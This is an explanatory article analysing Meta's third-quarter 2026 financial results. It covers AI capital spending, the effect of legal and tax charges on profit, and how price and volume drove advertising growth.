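# Meta's third-quarter 2026 results and its AI spending

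## What Meta reported, and the terms needed to read it

Meta Platforms is the US technology company that runs Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. On 21 October 2026 it reported its results for July to September, the third quarter of its financial year. In that day's press release, Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion, up 26% from the same quarter of 2025. The company spent $34.9 billion that quarter, more than the cash its operations generated, on servers, data centres and other long-lived assets as it built up its capacity for artificial intelligence (AI).

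### How Meta earns its money

Advertising brought in $63.06 billion in the third quarter, almost 98% of Meta's revenue, based on figures in Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Most of the rest came from smaller lines such as business messaging on WhatsApp and paid subscriptions. Most people use Meta's apps for free, and businesses pay to place ads among the posts and videos. According to Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for January to March, businesses pay either by the number of impressions, each of which is one showing of an ad to one user, or by the number of actions users take, such as clicks.

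The audience for this advertising averaged 3.64 billion people a day in September 2026, counting everyone who used at least one of the main apps. That was about 3% more than a year before. The count is an estimate because many people have several accounts, and Meta puts its likely error at about 3%, as large as the year's growth.

Meta reports its results in two segments. Family of Apps covers Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger, Threads and related services. Reality Labs makes virtual-reality headsets, smart glasses and the software for them. *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese trade site DoNews, gives the results for each segment. Family of Apps made an operating profit of $17.12 billion on revenue of $64.16 billion. Reality Labs lost $4.13 billion on revenue of $443 million, or more than nine dollars for each dollar of sales.

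Meta has no separate segment for AI. It counts its work on generative AI and "superintelligence" (AI that would far exceed human abilities) mainly within Family of Apps, alongside the cost of running Instagram and selling advertisements. So people outside the company can't look up what AI cost or earned in the quarter.

### The quarter in figures

The table compares the quarter with the third quarter of 2025. For 2026, the rows down to the tax rate come from Meta's release, operating cash flow comes from 杨, and the remaining rows come from Xinhua. The 2025 column comes from Meta's release a year earlier (Meta, 2025). Amounts are in billions of dollars, except percentages and earnings per share.

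| | Q3 2026 | Q3 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 64.60 | 51.24 | +26% |
| Costs and expenses | 51.61 | 30.71 | +68% |
| Operating income | 12.99 | 20.54 | −37% |
| Operating margin | 20% | 40% | −20 points |
| Provision for income taxes | 3.14 | 18.95 | −83% |
| Effective tax rate | 24% | 87% | −63 points |
| Net income | 9.86 | 2.71 | +264% |
| Diluted earnings per share | $3.83 | $1.05 | +265% |
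| Capital expenditures | 34.91 | 19.37 | +80% |
| Operating cash flow | 32.79 | 30.00 | +9% |
| Free cash flow | −2.12 | 10.62 | −12.74 |

Operating income fell by more than a third because an unusual $9.89 billion legal settlement raised costs in the third quarter of 2026. Net income still more than tripled, because a one-time tax charge of $15.93 billion had wiped out most of it in the same quarter of 2025.

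Press accounts of the quarter may contain errors. Gerut (2026), in the Fortune report *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, dates the $20.5 billion of operating income to the second quarter of 2025, but both of Meta's releases place it in the third quarter of that year.

### How profit and cash move apart

Suppose a small firm sells advertising space on a website. In its first year it receives $1,000 from customers, pays $600 for wages and electricity, and buys a $500 server that it expects to use for five years.

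The $500 is a capital expenditure, money spent on a long-lived asset. The firm charges a fifth of it, $100, against profit in each of the five years, rather than the whole sum in the first. This yearly charge is called depreciation. It brings costs and expenses for the first year to $700. Operating income, which is revenue minus costs and expenses before interest and tax, is $300. The operating margin is operating income as a share of revenue, here 30%.

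The firm received $1,000 in cash from customers and spent $600 running the business, so its operating cash flow was $400. Depreciation doesn't reduce this figure, because no money leaves the firm when it writes down the value of a server. The firm also spent $500 on the server. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capital expenditures, so it was minus $100. The firm ended the year with $100 less in the bank even though it made a profit of $300.

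If nothing else changes, operating income is $300 and free cash flow is $400 in each of the next four years. Over the five years both add up to $1,500, so they differ only in timing.

But it closes only because the firm stopped buying servers. Suppose the firm buys three more in its second year. Free cash flow immediately drops to minus $1,100. Depreciation rises to $400 a year, and with revenue still at $1,000, operating income falls to zero. The firm returns to its old profit only if the new servers bring in $300 a year more than they cost to run.

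Meta is like the firm that keeps buying. In its filing for the first quarter of 2026, it reported capital expenditures of $19.84 billion and depreciation on property and equipment of $5.68 billion. Most of the cost of those purchases had not yet been deducted from profit.

Meta defines capital expenditures to include principal payments on finance leases, which work much like buying on credit. In the third quarter of 2025, it paid $18.83 billion for property and equipment and $0.55 billion in lease principal. Subtracting both from operating cash flow of $30.00 billion left free cash flow of $10.62 billion. Rent for capacity on another company's cloud service is an ordinary expense, so it lowers profit immediately and is not part of capital expenditures. A company can therefore shift AI costs between capital expenditures and ordinary expenses by choosing whether to buy or rent.

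The remaining rows of the table show how operating income becomes net income and earnings per share. Net income is operating income plus interest and other income, minus the provision for income taxes. The provision is an accounting charge and can differ greatly from the tax a company pays in the period. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta's provision was $18.95 billion, but it paid $749 million in cash taxes. The effective tax rate is the provision as a share of income before tax. Diluted earnings per share is net income divided by the number of shares, including those the company may still have to issue, for instance to employees.

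### Where the figures come from

Meta publishes its quarterly results in stages, starting with a press release. The July release for the second quarter (Meta, 2026) is typical. It begins with a quotation from Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive, and a short table of results. The chief financial officer's outlook comes next and contains the company's guidance, which is its published forecast of revenue, expenses and capital expenditures. The release then gives the income statement, balance sheet, cash flow statement, results by segment and a calculation of free cash flow. Meta includes this calculation because US accounting rules do not define free cash flow and companies work it out differently. It also warns that the measure does not represent money left over to spend as it likes.

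The earnings call takes place the same afternoon. Zuckerberg and the chief financial officer read prepared remarks and then answer analysts' questions. They explain the company's results and give many measurements that don't appear in its accounts. In Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), for example, the finance chief Susan Li said an AI system that ranks advertisements had increased conversions on app advertisements by nearly 3%. A conversion is an action the advertiser wants, such as a purchase or a sign-up. Li did not describe the test behind the number, so listeners can't check it.

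The fullest account is the Form 10-Q, the quarterly report that US companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the market regulator. It repeats the financial statements, which are still unaudited, and adds explanatory notes, management's discussion of what changed and why, legal proceedings and risk factors. Meta's filing for the first quarter of 2026 runs to 96 pages, more than a third of them on risks. According to the notes, at the end of March Meta had $237.67 billion of signed contracts that it could not cancel, mostly for cloud capacity, servers and data centres.

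### How the spending grew, and what Zuckerberg claims for it

By October 2025 Meta had created Meta Superintelligence Labs, a unit for building frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available. On that month's earnings call, Zuckerberg argued for building computing capacity early. He said Meta would then be ready if superintelligence came soon, and the advertising business could use the extra capacity if it came late. In the worst case, Meta would slow its building for a while and grow into what it had. In its earnings release that day, Meta forecast capital expenditures of $70–72 billion for 2025 and warned that the increase in 2026 would be "notably larger". Local 10's *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026* (2025), an Associated Press story, reported that the shares fell that evening and that Meta was offering AI experts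 very high pay. With its full-year results for 2025, Meta forecast total expenses of $162–169 billion for 2026 and expected infrastructure to account for most of the growth. In April, Meta (2026) announced the first model from the new unit. Capital expenditures rose from $19.8 billion in the first quarter to $31.1 billion in the second and $34.9 billion in the third. Meta now expects them to reach $135–145 billion for the full year, about twice the 2025 level. Since it had spent almost $86 billion by the end of September, even the low end of that range implies about $49 billion in the last three months of the year.

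In the October 2026 release, Zuckerberg said, "Our investments are paying off, the core business is strong". He cited two milestones, Muse, a personal AI agent that Meta launched in September, and Muse Wonder, which he called the company's first frontier model.

The first half of that sentence is true only if the new assets, like the small firm's extra servers, bring in revenue that Meta would not have had without them, and enough of it to cover their depreciation and running costs. The headline figures do not show whether they do. Capital expenditures nearly quadrupled, from $9.2 billion in the third quarter of 2024 to $34.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but revenue growth has not sped up so far. It was 26% in the third quarters of both 2025 and 2026.

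That comparison is somewhat unfair to Meta. The same percentage growth in a larger business adds more revenue, $13.4 billion against $10.7 billion the year before, and growth might have slowed without the AI work. Much of the spending also cannot have earned anything yet, since $61 billion of Meta's property was still under construction at the end of March 2026. The second half of Zuckerberg's sentence is easier to defend, but it does little to support the first half, because an advertising business with 3.64 billion daily users could be strong for reasons unrelated to the new data centres.

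## Removing the legal and tax charges to see the running business

Meta's net income rose 264% in the third quarter of 2026 while its operating income fell 37%, because two large charges distorted the comparison with a year earlier in opposite directions. A $15.93 billion tax charge had made the year-earlier net income unusually low, but it left operating income at an ordinary level. The $9.89 billion legal settlement then lowered operating income in the 2026 quarter.

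The settlement also distorted comparisons with forecasts. The Straits Times article *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026) described the $9.86 billion profit as almost 50% below what investors expected, which implies they expected a little under $20 billion. Meta would have come close to that without the settlement.

### The tax charge of 2025

The tax charge was a write-down of deferred tax assets, according to a summary of Meta's 2025 results by VectorShift, an AI software company. A deferred tax asset is an expected future tax saving that a company already counts among its assets. It arises, for example, when a company has deducted a cost from its reported profit but not yet on its tax return.

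In July 2025 the US enacted the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which let companies deduct research and equipment costs sooner. Large companies also face a minimum tax of 15% on the profits they report to shareholders. Bigger deductions reduce a company's ordinary tax bill, but once that bill falls below the minimum, further deductions save it little. Meta therefore wrote down future tax savings it no longer expected to use. The write-down did not use any cash, and Meta expected the new law to reduce its cash tax payments.

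There is little reason to object to removing the tax charge, since it came from a single change in the law and had nothing to do with how well Meta sold advertising. Removing the legal settlement is harder to justify.

### The settlement over teen mental health

State attorneys general sued Meta in 2023. A federal trial began in California on 18 August 2026, and the two sides announced a settlement eight days later. According to the California Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), the states had alleged that Meta built features into Instagram and Facebook that drive compulsive use by children and teenagers, and misled families about the risks. They also accused the company of illegally collecting data from children under 13.

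At trial, four states brought consumer-protection claims and 29 brought claims under the federal law on children's online privacy, according to The Star's *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026). The wider settlement included 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia, according to Meta's announcement (2026). New Mexico and Florida did not join, Schuettler (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*.

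Meta agreed to change its apps for users under 18 in the participating states and territories. Teenagers get a combined limit of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram, and the apps block them between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either restriction, though neither applies to direct messages. Meta will also mute most notifications during school hours, hide the number of likes and let teenagers choose a non-personalised feed. An independent auditor will check compliance every year for five years.

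Meta will pay up to about $18 billion in yearly instalments over ten years. The states are guaranteed about $12.7 billion of this. The other $5.3 billion depends on whether two competitors, TikTok and YouTube, adopt a one-hour daily limit, a night-time block and age checks, and each pay a sum matching the $5.3 billion. Half of Meta's $5.3 billion depends on TikTok's payment and half on YouTube's. Neither company has an obvious reason to volunteer billions of dollars, so Meta may never owe this part.

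The states' own totals are slightly lower. The California Attorney General's Office puts the maximum at $17 billion, and the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, in *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta* (2026), gives $17.1 billion.

The charge against profit was smaller than any of these sums. US accounting rules require a company to record a legal loss once it is probable and can be estimated. Meta therefore had to record the unconditional payments when it settled, although it will pay most of the cash in later years. The conditional payments would not meet that test while TikTok and YouTube hold back.

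Discounting could explain the remaining gap between $12.7 billion and $9.89 billion, since money due in several years is worth less than money due today. Ten yearly payments of $1.27 billion, discounted at 5% a year, are worth about $9.8 billion now. If Meta discounted the payments, it will charge the other $2.8 billion or so gradually over the ten years, like interest on a loan. Or Meta may have recorded part of the cost earlier. Its second-quarter results included $2.40 billion of legal charges, some of which may have been for the same case.

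Removing the charge doesn't remove the effect of the agreement's new rules for teenagers, which could lower revenue for years because less time on the apps means fewer advertisements shown. The rules are very unlikely to have lowered revenue by September, because the terms needed a judge's approval and Meta had months to introduce them. The effect could grow if TikTok and YouTube join, since Meta's daily limit would then fall to one hour per app and the night-time block would run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

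### The quarter without the two charges

Without the $9.89 billion in charges, operating income would have risen 11% year over year, from $20.54 billion to $22.88 billion, rather than falling to $12.99 billion. Costs and expenses would have been $41.72 billion rather than $51.61 billion, an increase of 36% rather than 68%. Costs would still have grown faster than revenue, so the operating margin would have fallen from 40% to 35%.

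The settlement also reduced Meta's tax, so it lowered earnings per share by less than the full charge. Gerut puts earnings at $7.40 a share without the charge, compared with the reported $3.83. The difference of $3.57 a share, multiplied by about 2.57 billion shares, is $9.19 billion. That is $0.70 billion less than the charge, so the settlement cut Meta's tax by only about 7 cents for each dollar it cost.

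The federal tax rate on company profits is 21%, so Meta apparently expects to deduct only about a third of the settlement. That would fit US tax law, which generally bars companies from deducting penalties paid to governments but allows some deductions for compensation. The limited deduction also explains the quarter's high effective tax rate of 24%. The charge reduced income before tax by a much larger proportion than it reduced the tax, and without the charge the rate would have been about 17%.

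Adding the $15.93 billion tax charge back to third-quarter 2025 net income of $2.71 billion gives $18.64 billion. Without the charge, earnings for that quarter were $7.25 a share, according to VectorShift's summary.

The table compares the two corrected quarters. The 2026 tax and net income figures are approximations derived from earnings per share. Amounts are in billions of dollars, except percentages and earnings per share.

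| | Q3 2026 without the legal charge | Q3 2025 without the tax charge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 64.60 | 51.24 | +26% |
| Costs and expenses | 41.72 | 30.71 | +36% |
| Operating income | 22.88 | 20.54 | +11% |
| Operating margin | 35% | 40% | −5 points |
| Interest and other income, net | 0.01 | 1.13 | −1.12 |
| Income before tax | 22.89 | 21.66 | +6% |
| Provision for income taxes | 3.84 | 3.02 | +27% |
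| Effective tax rate | 17% | 14% | +3 points |
| Net income | 19.05 | 18.64 | +2% |
| Diluted earnings per share | $7.40 | $7.25 | +2% |

Operating income grew by 11%, but shareholders' earnings grew by only 2%. The higher tax rate explains part of the difference. The rest comes from interest and other income, which added $1.13 billion to profit in 2025 but almost nothing in 2026. Increased borrowing is a likely cause of that drop. Meta's debt was $28.8 billion in September 2025, according to VectorShift's summary, and Meta reported long-term debt of $83.66 billion at the end of June 2026. Interest and other income also includes gains and losses on investments, so interest may not explain all of the drop.

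On the corrected figures, Meta's revenue was $13.36 billion higher than a year earlier and its costs were about $11.0 billion higher. It therefore kept 18 cents of each additional dollar of revenue as operating income. In the third quarter of 2025, it kept 40 cents of each dollar of total revenue.

Meta's results look even worse when compared with the first quarter of 2026, when it made operating income of $22.87 billion on revenue of $56.31 billion, a margin of 41%. By the third quarter, revenue had grown by $8.29 billion, but operating income, even excluding the settlement, had grown by only about $10 million because costs had risen by almost as much as revenue.

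### Where the other costs grew

Reality Labs did not cause the fall in Meta's margin. Its loss narrowed from $4.43 billion to $4.13 billion over the year, while its revenue fell from $470 million to $443 million. Its costs, the sum of its loss and revenue, therefore fell from $4.90 billion to about $4.57 billion.

All of the growth therefore came from Family of Apps. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta (2025) reported an operating profit of $24.97 billion for this segment on revenue of $50.77 billion, a margin of 49%. A year later, the segment's operating profit was $17.12 billion. The settlement concerned Facebook and Instagram, so its cost belongs to this segment. Adding it back raises the profit to about $27.0 billion and the margin to 42%. Excluding the settlement, the segment's costs rose by 44%, from $25.8 billion to $37.2 billion, while its revenue rose by 26%.

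Family of Apps also bears most of Meta's AI costs. In its January 2026 outlook, Meta expected most of the year's growth in expenses to come from infrastructure, including rented cloud capacity, higher depreciation and operating costs. It expected employee pay to be the second-largest contributor, mainly because it was hiring technical staff for AI. This full-year forecast doesn't give the exact split for the third quarter, but the number of employees suggests that infrastructure added more to expenses than pay did.

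Meta had 78,865 employees at the end of 2025. In May 2026 it announced that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly a tenth of its staff. The official count of 75,472 at the end of June still included most of the people affected. By the end of September the count had fallen to 66,775, about 15% lower than at the start of the year. Costs apart from the settlement rose by more than a third over the year to September, while the workforce shrank. Pay per person may have risen sharply, especially for AI researchers, but pay alone seems unlikely to explain the increase.

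The job cuts also make the third quarter, corrected to exclude the settlement, look a little better than it should. Meta charged $1.18 billion for severance in the second quarter, so the third-quarter figures include the savings from a smaller payroll but exclude much of the cost of the cuts.

Gerut reported that Meta plans to move some of its investment from Reality Labs to AI. The sums available are small relative to Meta's AI spending, since Reality Labs' entire costs for the quarter equaled about 13% of the company's capital expenditures. The shift would also leave Meta's total costs unchanged, although it could improve Reality Labs' results and worsen those of Family of Apps.

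### Whether the legal charge was a one-off

Companies and analysts usually leave out a charge when they think it will not recur. The agreement with the states will not recur in the narrow sense that Meta will not settle the same claims with them again. But the corrected profit is a fair guide to later years only if legal costs of similar size are rare. Meta had paid large sums before, including $5 billion to the Federal Trade Commission in 2019 over privacy and $1.4 billion to Texas in 2024 over facial recognition.

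In October 2025, Meta warned investors that trials over young users in 2026 might lead to a material loss. It repeated the warning in January. Its legal charges then totaled $12.29 billion across the second and third quarters of 2026.

On 21 October, hours before Meta published its results, a judge in New Mexico ordered it to pay the state $25 billion. The privacy case was unrelated to the settlement over teenagers and arose from the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consulting firm harvested Facebook users' data to target advertisements during the 2016 US election. In September 2026, a jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer-protection law more than 43 million times by making misleading public statements about how it handled personal data. According to Schuettler, Judge Francis Mathew found that the deception was intentional.

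State law allows a penalty of up to $5,000 per violation. The jury counted 43.9 million violations, so the maximum was $219 billion. The judge started from that figure and reduced it, according to *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026). The final penalty is about $570 per violation. The penalty grows by 15% a year until Meta pays, so a year-long appeal would add $3.75 billion if Meta lost.

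Meta said it would appeal and was confident of winning. Its chief legal officer argued that the state was trying to tax speech. A higher court could find much to examine in the size of the award, which depends on counting tens of millions of separate violations. But the judge had already cut the sum by almost 90%, and both he and the jury had found against Meta on the facts.

The $9.89 billion charge covers only the agreement with the other states. The accounting rule that governed that settlement would also require Meta to charge the $25 billion New Mexico penalty once it considered a loss probable and could estimate the amount, so its reported profit depends partly on how confident it is in its appeal. If Meta had charged the full penalty in the third quarter, it would have made an operating loss of about $12 billion. The penalty is larger than Meta's corrected operating income for the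 quarter.

The agreement with the states does not directly affect thousands of similar pending lawsuits by individuals and school districts, as the privacy group EPIC noted in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). Meta avoided the first trial of a school district's claim by settling in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sidesteps School Social Media Lawsuit* (2026). Even small payments to so many plaintiffs could total a large sum. With the October results, finance chief Susan Li again warned of legal and regulatory risks, including further trials over young users.

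Some disputes are more likely to reduce Meta's revenue or change its working practices than to lead to a single large payment. In 2025 Meta warned that the European Commission could require changes to its less personalised advertising, which could significantly reduce its European revenue. In Washington State, Meta is challenging a law on the disclosure of political advertising. Law360 reported in *Meta Wins Stay Of Wash. Ad Case Amid High Court Cert. Bid* that a judge there suspended an order to comply while the company asks the US Supreme Court to review the law. Adjusting a quarter's results for legal charges would not correct for these losses, because they would appear as lower sales or higher running costs.

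Corrected operating income, which treats the legal charge as a one-off, was $22.88 billion, or $2.34 billion higher than a year earlier. That growth would disappear if legal charges ran $2.34 billion a quarter, or about $9.4 billion a year, above their 2025 level. The $12.29 billion that Meta recorded in legal charges in the second and third quarters of 2026 already exceeds that yearly amount, and the New Mexico penalty would be more than two and a half times that amount. Meta is unlikely to face a settlement with almost every state each year, so leaving the charge out is reasonable for judging how the advertising business ran in the quarter. But $22.88 billion a quarter is too high as a forecast of the profit left for shareholders unless Meta wins most of the cases still in court.

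## Splitting advertising growth into volume and price

Legal charges reduce Meta's profit but not its revenue, so the 26% revenue growth needs no correction. Rijo (2026), in *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows*, found in the third-quarter Form 10-Q that Meta had set aside an undisclosed sum for the privacy penalty, so corrected operating income may already include part of that cost and need a further correction.

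Advertising accounted for 97% of revenue growth. It brought in $63.06 billion, up 25.9% from $50.08 billion a year earlier, based on Xinhua's figures. Over the same period, ad impressions rose 10% and the average price per ad rose 14%, according to 杨.

Advertising revenue is the number of impressions multiplied by their average price, so growth of 10% in impressions and 14% in price gives 1.10 × 1.14 = 1.254, or revenue growth of 25.4%. Rounding explains the half-point gap to 25.9%. Impression growth that Meta rounds to 10% could be anywhere from 9.5% to 10.5%, and price growth rounded to 14% could be from 13.5% to 14.5%, so revenue growth could be between 24.3% and 26.5%.

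Meta calculates the average price by dividing advertising revenue by the number of impressions, so multiplying price by impressions always gives the revenue it reported. This match is therefore not an independent check on Meta's figures.

Price contributed more than volume to the $12.98 billion increase in advertising revenue. Selling 10% more ads at the old prices would have added about $5.0 billion, and charging 14% more for the old number of ads would have added about $7.0 billion. The higher price on the extra ads added another $0.7 billion, and the remaining $0.3 billion or so comes from rounding. In the third quarter of 2025, volume contributed more, with impressions up 14% and the average price up 10%.

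### What determines the number of ads

An average of 3.64 billion people used the apps each day in September 2026, about 100 million (2.8%) more than a year earlier and 40 million more than in June. Ad impressions rose 10%, or about 7% per daily user (1.10 ÷ 1.028), so most of the increase came from showing each person more ads.

Impressions per person depend on how long people spend in the apps and how many ads Meta shows them. Meta can raise impressions per person by recommending posts that keep people scrolling, placing ads closer together, or showing ads in new places, such as Threads and WhatsApp. Placing ads closer together brings in money at once but may annoy people into leaving sooner. Ads in new places don't add to the number in the older apps, but they may sell cheaply until advertisers learn whether they work.

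Video was an important source of impressions in 2025. Longport's *Meta Platforms (META) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* attributes impression growth in all regions to higher engagement and user numbers, "particularly on video surfaces".

The number of users doesn't reliably indicate how many ads Meta shows. It includes people who open only WhatsApp, where ads are newer and fewer than on Instagram. Average daily users fell from 3.58 billion in December 2025 to 3.56 billion in March 2026, which Meta attributed to internet disruptions in Iran and a restriction on WhatsApp in Russia. Ad impressions still grew 19% year over year that quarter.

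### What determines the price

Meta sells most of its advertising space by auction. When someone opens Instagram, advertisers bid for the next ad slot, and Meta weights each bid by the chance that this person will do what the advertiser wants. The price of an impression therefore depends on that chance as well as on how much advertisers are willing to spend.

Suppose a shoe shop will spend $20 on ads for each sale, and 50,000 impressions bring it 50 sales. Each impression is worth 2 cents to the shop. If Meta gets better at finding people who want shoes, the same 50,000 impressions might bring 57 sales. Each impression is then worth 2.28 cents, 14% more, and the shop still spends $20 on ads per sale.

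The price would also rise by 14% if conversions stayed the same but a rival shop started bidding for the same people. The shoe shop would then pay $22.80 for a sale that used to cost $20, which gives it a reason to try advertising elsewhere. In the earlier case, it has a reason to spend more with Meta. Meta's average price per ad rises by the same amount in both cases.

According to Longport, Meta attributed the 10% price rise in the third quarter of 2025 to higher demand from advertisers, largely because ads performed better. For 2026, Meta again credited AI systems with helping the business but did not specify how much of the revenue growth came from them, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). Rijo reported that online commerce advertisers led the growth in the third quarter. Online shops can measure sales from an ad more easily than a soft drink maker can, so they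 are likely to increase spending quickly when ads start to work better, though they can also cut it quickly when sales weaken.

The average price can change even when no advertiser pays more or less, because ads cost far more in some countries and formats than in others. If a company shows 1,000 ads in a rich country at 2 cents each and 1,000 in a poor country at 0.2 cents each, its average price is 1.1 cents. Showing another 1,000 ads in the poor country lowers the average by 27%, to 0.8 cents, even though it raises revenue by 9%.

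This effect held back Meta's average price in the third quarter of 2025, when some of the growth in impressions came from regions and formats that earn less per ad, as Marketing Dive reported. The effect may have been weaker a year later. If growth in impressions slowed from 14% to 10% mainly where ads are cheap, part of the faster rise in price came from a change in the mix of ads. Worldwide averages are not enough to determine how large that part was.

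Exchange rates also affect the average price per ad, because Meta reports in dollars but bills many advertisers in other currencies. An ad that costs €100 brings in $110 when a euro is worth $1.10 and $117 when it is worth $1.17, so its price in dollars rises by 6% although the advertiser pays the same. To remove this effect, Meta converts the current quarter's foreign revenue at the exchange rates of the same months a year earlier, and publishes the resulting growth rate as growth at constant currency.

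### Is growth slowing?

Meta's total revenue grew 33% in the first quarter of 2026, 28% in the second and 26% in the third. The table compares these quarters with the two before them. The third-quarter figures for impressions, price and users come from 杨, and the rest come from Meta's quarterly releases.

| Quarter | Revenue ($ billion) | Revenue growth | Growth in impressions | Growth in average price | Daily users (billion) |
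|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 51.24 | 26% | 14% | 10% | 3.54 |
| Q4 2025 | 59.89 | 24% | 18% | 6% | 3.58 |
| Q1 2026 | 56.31 | 33% | 19% | 12% | 3.56 |
| Q2 2026 | 60.80 | 28% | 14% | 12% | 3.60 |
| Q3 2026 | 64.60 | 26% | 10% | 14% | 3.64 |

Exchange rates make the 2026 slowdown look larger than it is. Favourable rates added $1.75 billion to first-quarter revenue, which grew 33%, or 29% at constant currency. They added $685 million in the second quarter, when growth at constant currency was 27%. In its July release, Meta (2026) assumed that exchange rates would reduce third-quarter growth by about one percentage point. If they did, growth at constant currency was about 27% again.

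Such assumptions can be wrong, as in April, when Meta expected exchange rates to add about two points to second-quarter growth and they added 1.4. Even allowing for a similar error, growth appears to have slowed after the first quarter and then held roughly steady. It also appears a little faster than the 25% at constant currency that Meta reported for the third quarter of 2025.

The dollar amounts support this reading. Revenue was $14.0 billion higher than a year earlier in the first quarter, $13.3 billion higher in the second and $13.4 billion higher in the third. Percentage growth fell partly because the year-earlier base was larger each quarter. Revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was 21% above that of the first.

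The mix of volume and price behind advertising growth has changed much more than the growth rate. Growth in impressions nearly halved between the first and third quarters, from 19% to 10%. User growth only slowed from 4% to 3%, so the slowdown in impressions came mostly from the number of ads each person saw. Impressions per daily user rose roughly 14% year over year in the first quarter, 11% in the second and 7% in the third.

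Prices made up for most of this. Reported price growth rose only from 12% to 14%, but the weak dollar had inflated the earlier figure. Dividing constant-currency growth in advertising revenue by growth in impressions gives price growth of about 8% in the first quarter and 11% in the second. With the exchange rates Meta assumed in July, the third-quarter figure is about 15%.

The two trends are probably connected. In an auction, a company that offers more slots tends to get less for each. Across the four quarters for which constant-currency growth can be calculated or estimated, prices rose least when impressions grew fastest and most when they grew slowest. Four quarters are too few to prove much, and a changing mix of countries and formats would produce the same pattern. Still, the pattern is a reason not to treat volume and price as separate causes of growth. If Meta had shown 14% more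 ads in the third quarter of 2026, the price would probably have risen by less than 14%.

Growth from prices can be healthier than growth from volume, since it doesn't require people to look at more ads. But Meta has less direct control over prices. It can show more ads whenever it chooses, while prices rise only if advertisers get more from each ad or have more to spend. If conversions stopped improving or a recession cut advertisers' budgets, growth that relied on rising prices would slow quickly.

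### Revenue from other sources

Meta's apps earned about $1.10 billion from sources other than advertising in the third quarter, according to figures in 金融界's *Meta(META.US)Q3营收同比增长26%至646亿美元 近百亿诉讼费用拖累营业利润下滑37%* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. The amount was $690 million a year earlier, according to PPC Land, an online advertising trade site. This revenue includes WhatsApp messaging and subscriptions to Meta Verified, which gives accounts a verification badge.

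This revenue is growing more than twice as fast as advertising but is still very small. It rose 59% over the year, adding $0.41 billion, or 0.8 percentage points of Meta's 26% revenue growth. The quarter's total would pay for about three days of Meta's capital expenditures at the third-quarter rate. Growth has slowed from about 73% in each of the first two quarters of 2026, when this revenue was $885 million and $1.01 billion. Another year of 59% growth would bring it to about $1.7 billion a quarter, still well under 3% of Meta's current revenue.

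Reality Labs' revenue fell by $27 million from a strong third quarter of 2025, slightly reducing the total. Its sales had jumped 74% in that earlier quarter, partly because shops stocked up on Quest headsets before the holidays, PPC Land reported. Since other sources contributed so little, any return on Meta's AI spending this quarter had to come almost entirely through advertising.

### Limits on targeting

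Auction prices rise when Meta can predict who will buy, which requires data about people. Limits on that data would tend to lower the price of an ad rather than the number of ads, because the shoe shop would make fewer sales from the same 50,000 impressions if they reached a less well-chosen audience. Such limits therefore threaten price, the factor that now contributes most to growth.

Meta has warned most specifically about this in the European Union, where it offers users "Less Personalized Ads", an option that uses less of their data to select advertising. In January 2026, three months after its warning about European revenue, Meta announced that it had agreed further changes to this option with the European Commission and would begin introducing them that quarter. In April it still listed EU regulation among the matters that could significantly affect its results.

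The worldwide figures show no damage so far, as price growth at constant currency rose in both quarters after the changes began. But a worldwide average could hide a fall in European prices. If Europe brought in a fifth of advertising revenue, a 10% fall in prices there would lower the average by only two points, and strong price growth elsewhere could easily offset that. The effect also depends on how many Europeans choose the option, which may change as Meta presents it differently.

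Other companies can restrict Meta's data too. In its July release, Meta listed as a risk its dependence on data signals and mobile operating systems that it does not control. Apple and Google make those systems and set rules on what apps may collect, so either could weaken Meta's targeting without any new law. Meta also listed government actions that restrict access to its apps or its ability to sell ads in some countries, as Russia's restriction on WhatsApp did in part.

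The settlement over teenagers threatens the other factor, the number of impressions, whose growth is already slowing.

### Revenue guidance

In July, Meta forecast third-quarter revenue of $61–64 billion, which implied growth of 19–25%. Actual revenue was $64.60 billion, $0.6 billion above the top of the range and $2.1 billion above its midpoint. It also exceeded the $63.34 billion that analysts expected (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*).

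Meta also came close to the top of its range in the previous quarter, when it reported $60.80 billion against a forecast of $58–61 billion. Companies have good reason to forecast cautiously, since investors usually punish a miss more than they reward an equally large beat. The midpoint of Meta's guidance is therefore probably below what its managers expect.

Meta forecasts fourth-quarter revenue of $73–76 billion. Revenue in the same quarter of 2025 was $59.89 billion, so the range implies growth of 22–27%, with 24% at the midpoint. According to 杨, the forecast assumes that exchange rates will again reduce growth by about one percentage point. The midpoint is therefore about 25% at constant currency, which, taken literally, would be a modest slowdown from the third quarter.

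If Meta's fourth-quarter guidance is as cautious as its guidance for the previous two quarters, revenue growth would not slow. Revenue beat the midpoint of guidance by 2.2% in the second quarter and 3.4% in the third. Similar margins in the fourth would bring it to $76–77 billion, or growth of 27–29%. Two quarters are limited evidence, but the comparison with a year earlier is also easier, because prices rose only 6% in the fourth quarter of 2025, the smallest increase of the five quarters.

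The large jump from the third quarter is mostly seasonal, because advertisers spend heavily before Christmas. Meta's revenue rose 17% from the third quarter to the fourth in 2025, and the new guidance implies a rise of 13–18% this year. Online shops led the growth in the third quarter, so fourth-quarter revenue will depend more than usual on holiday sales.

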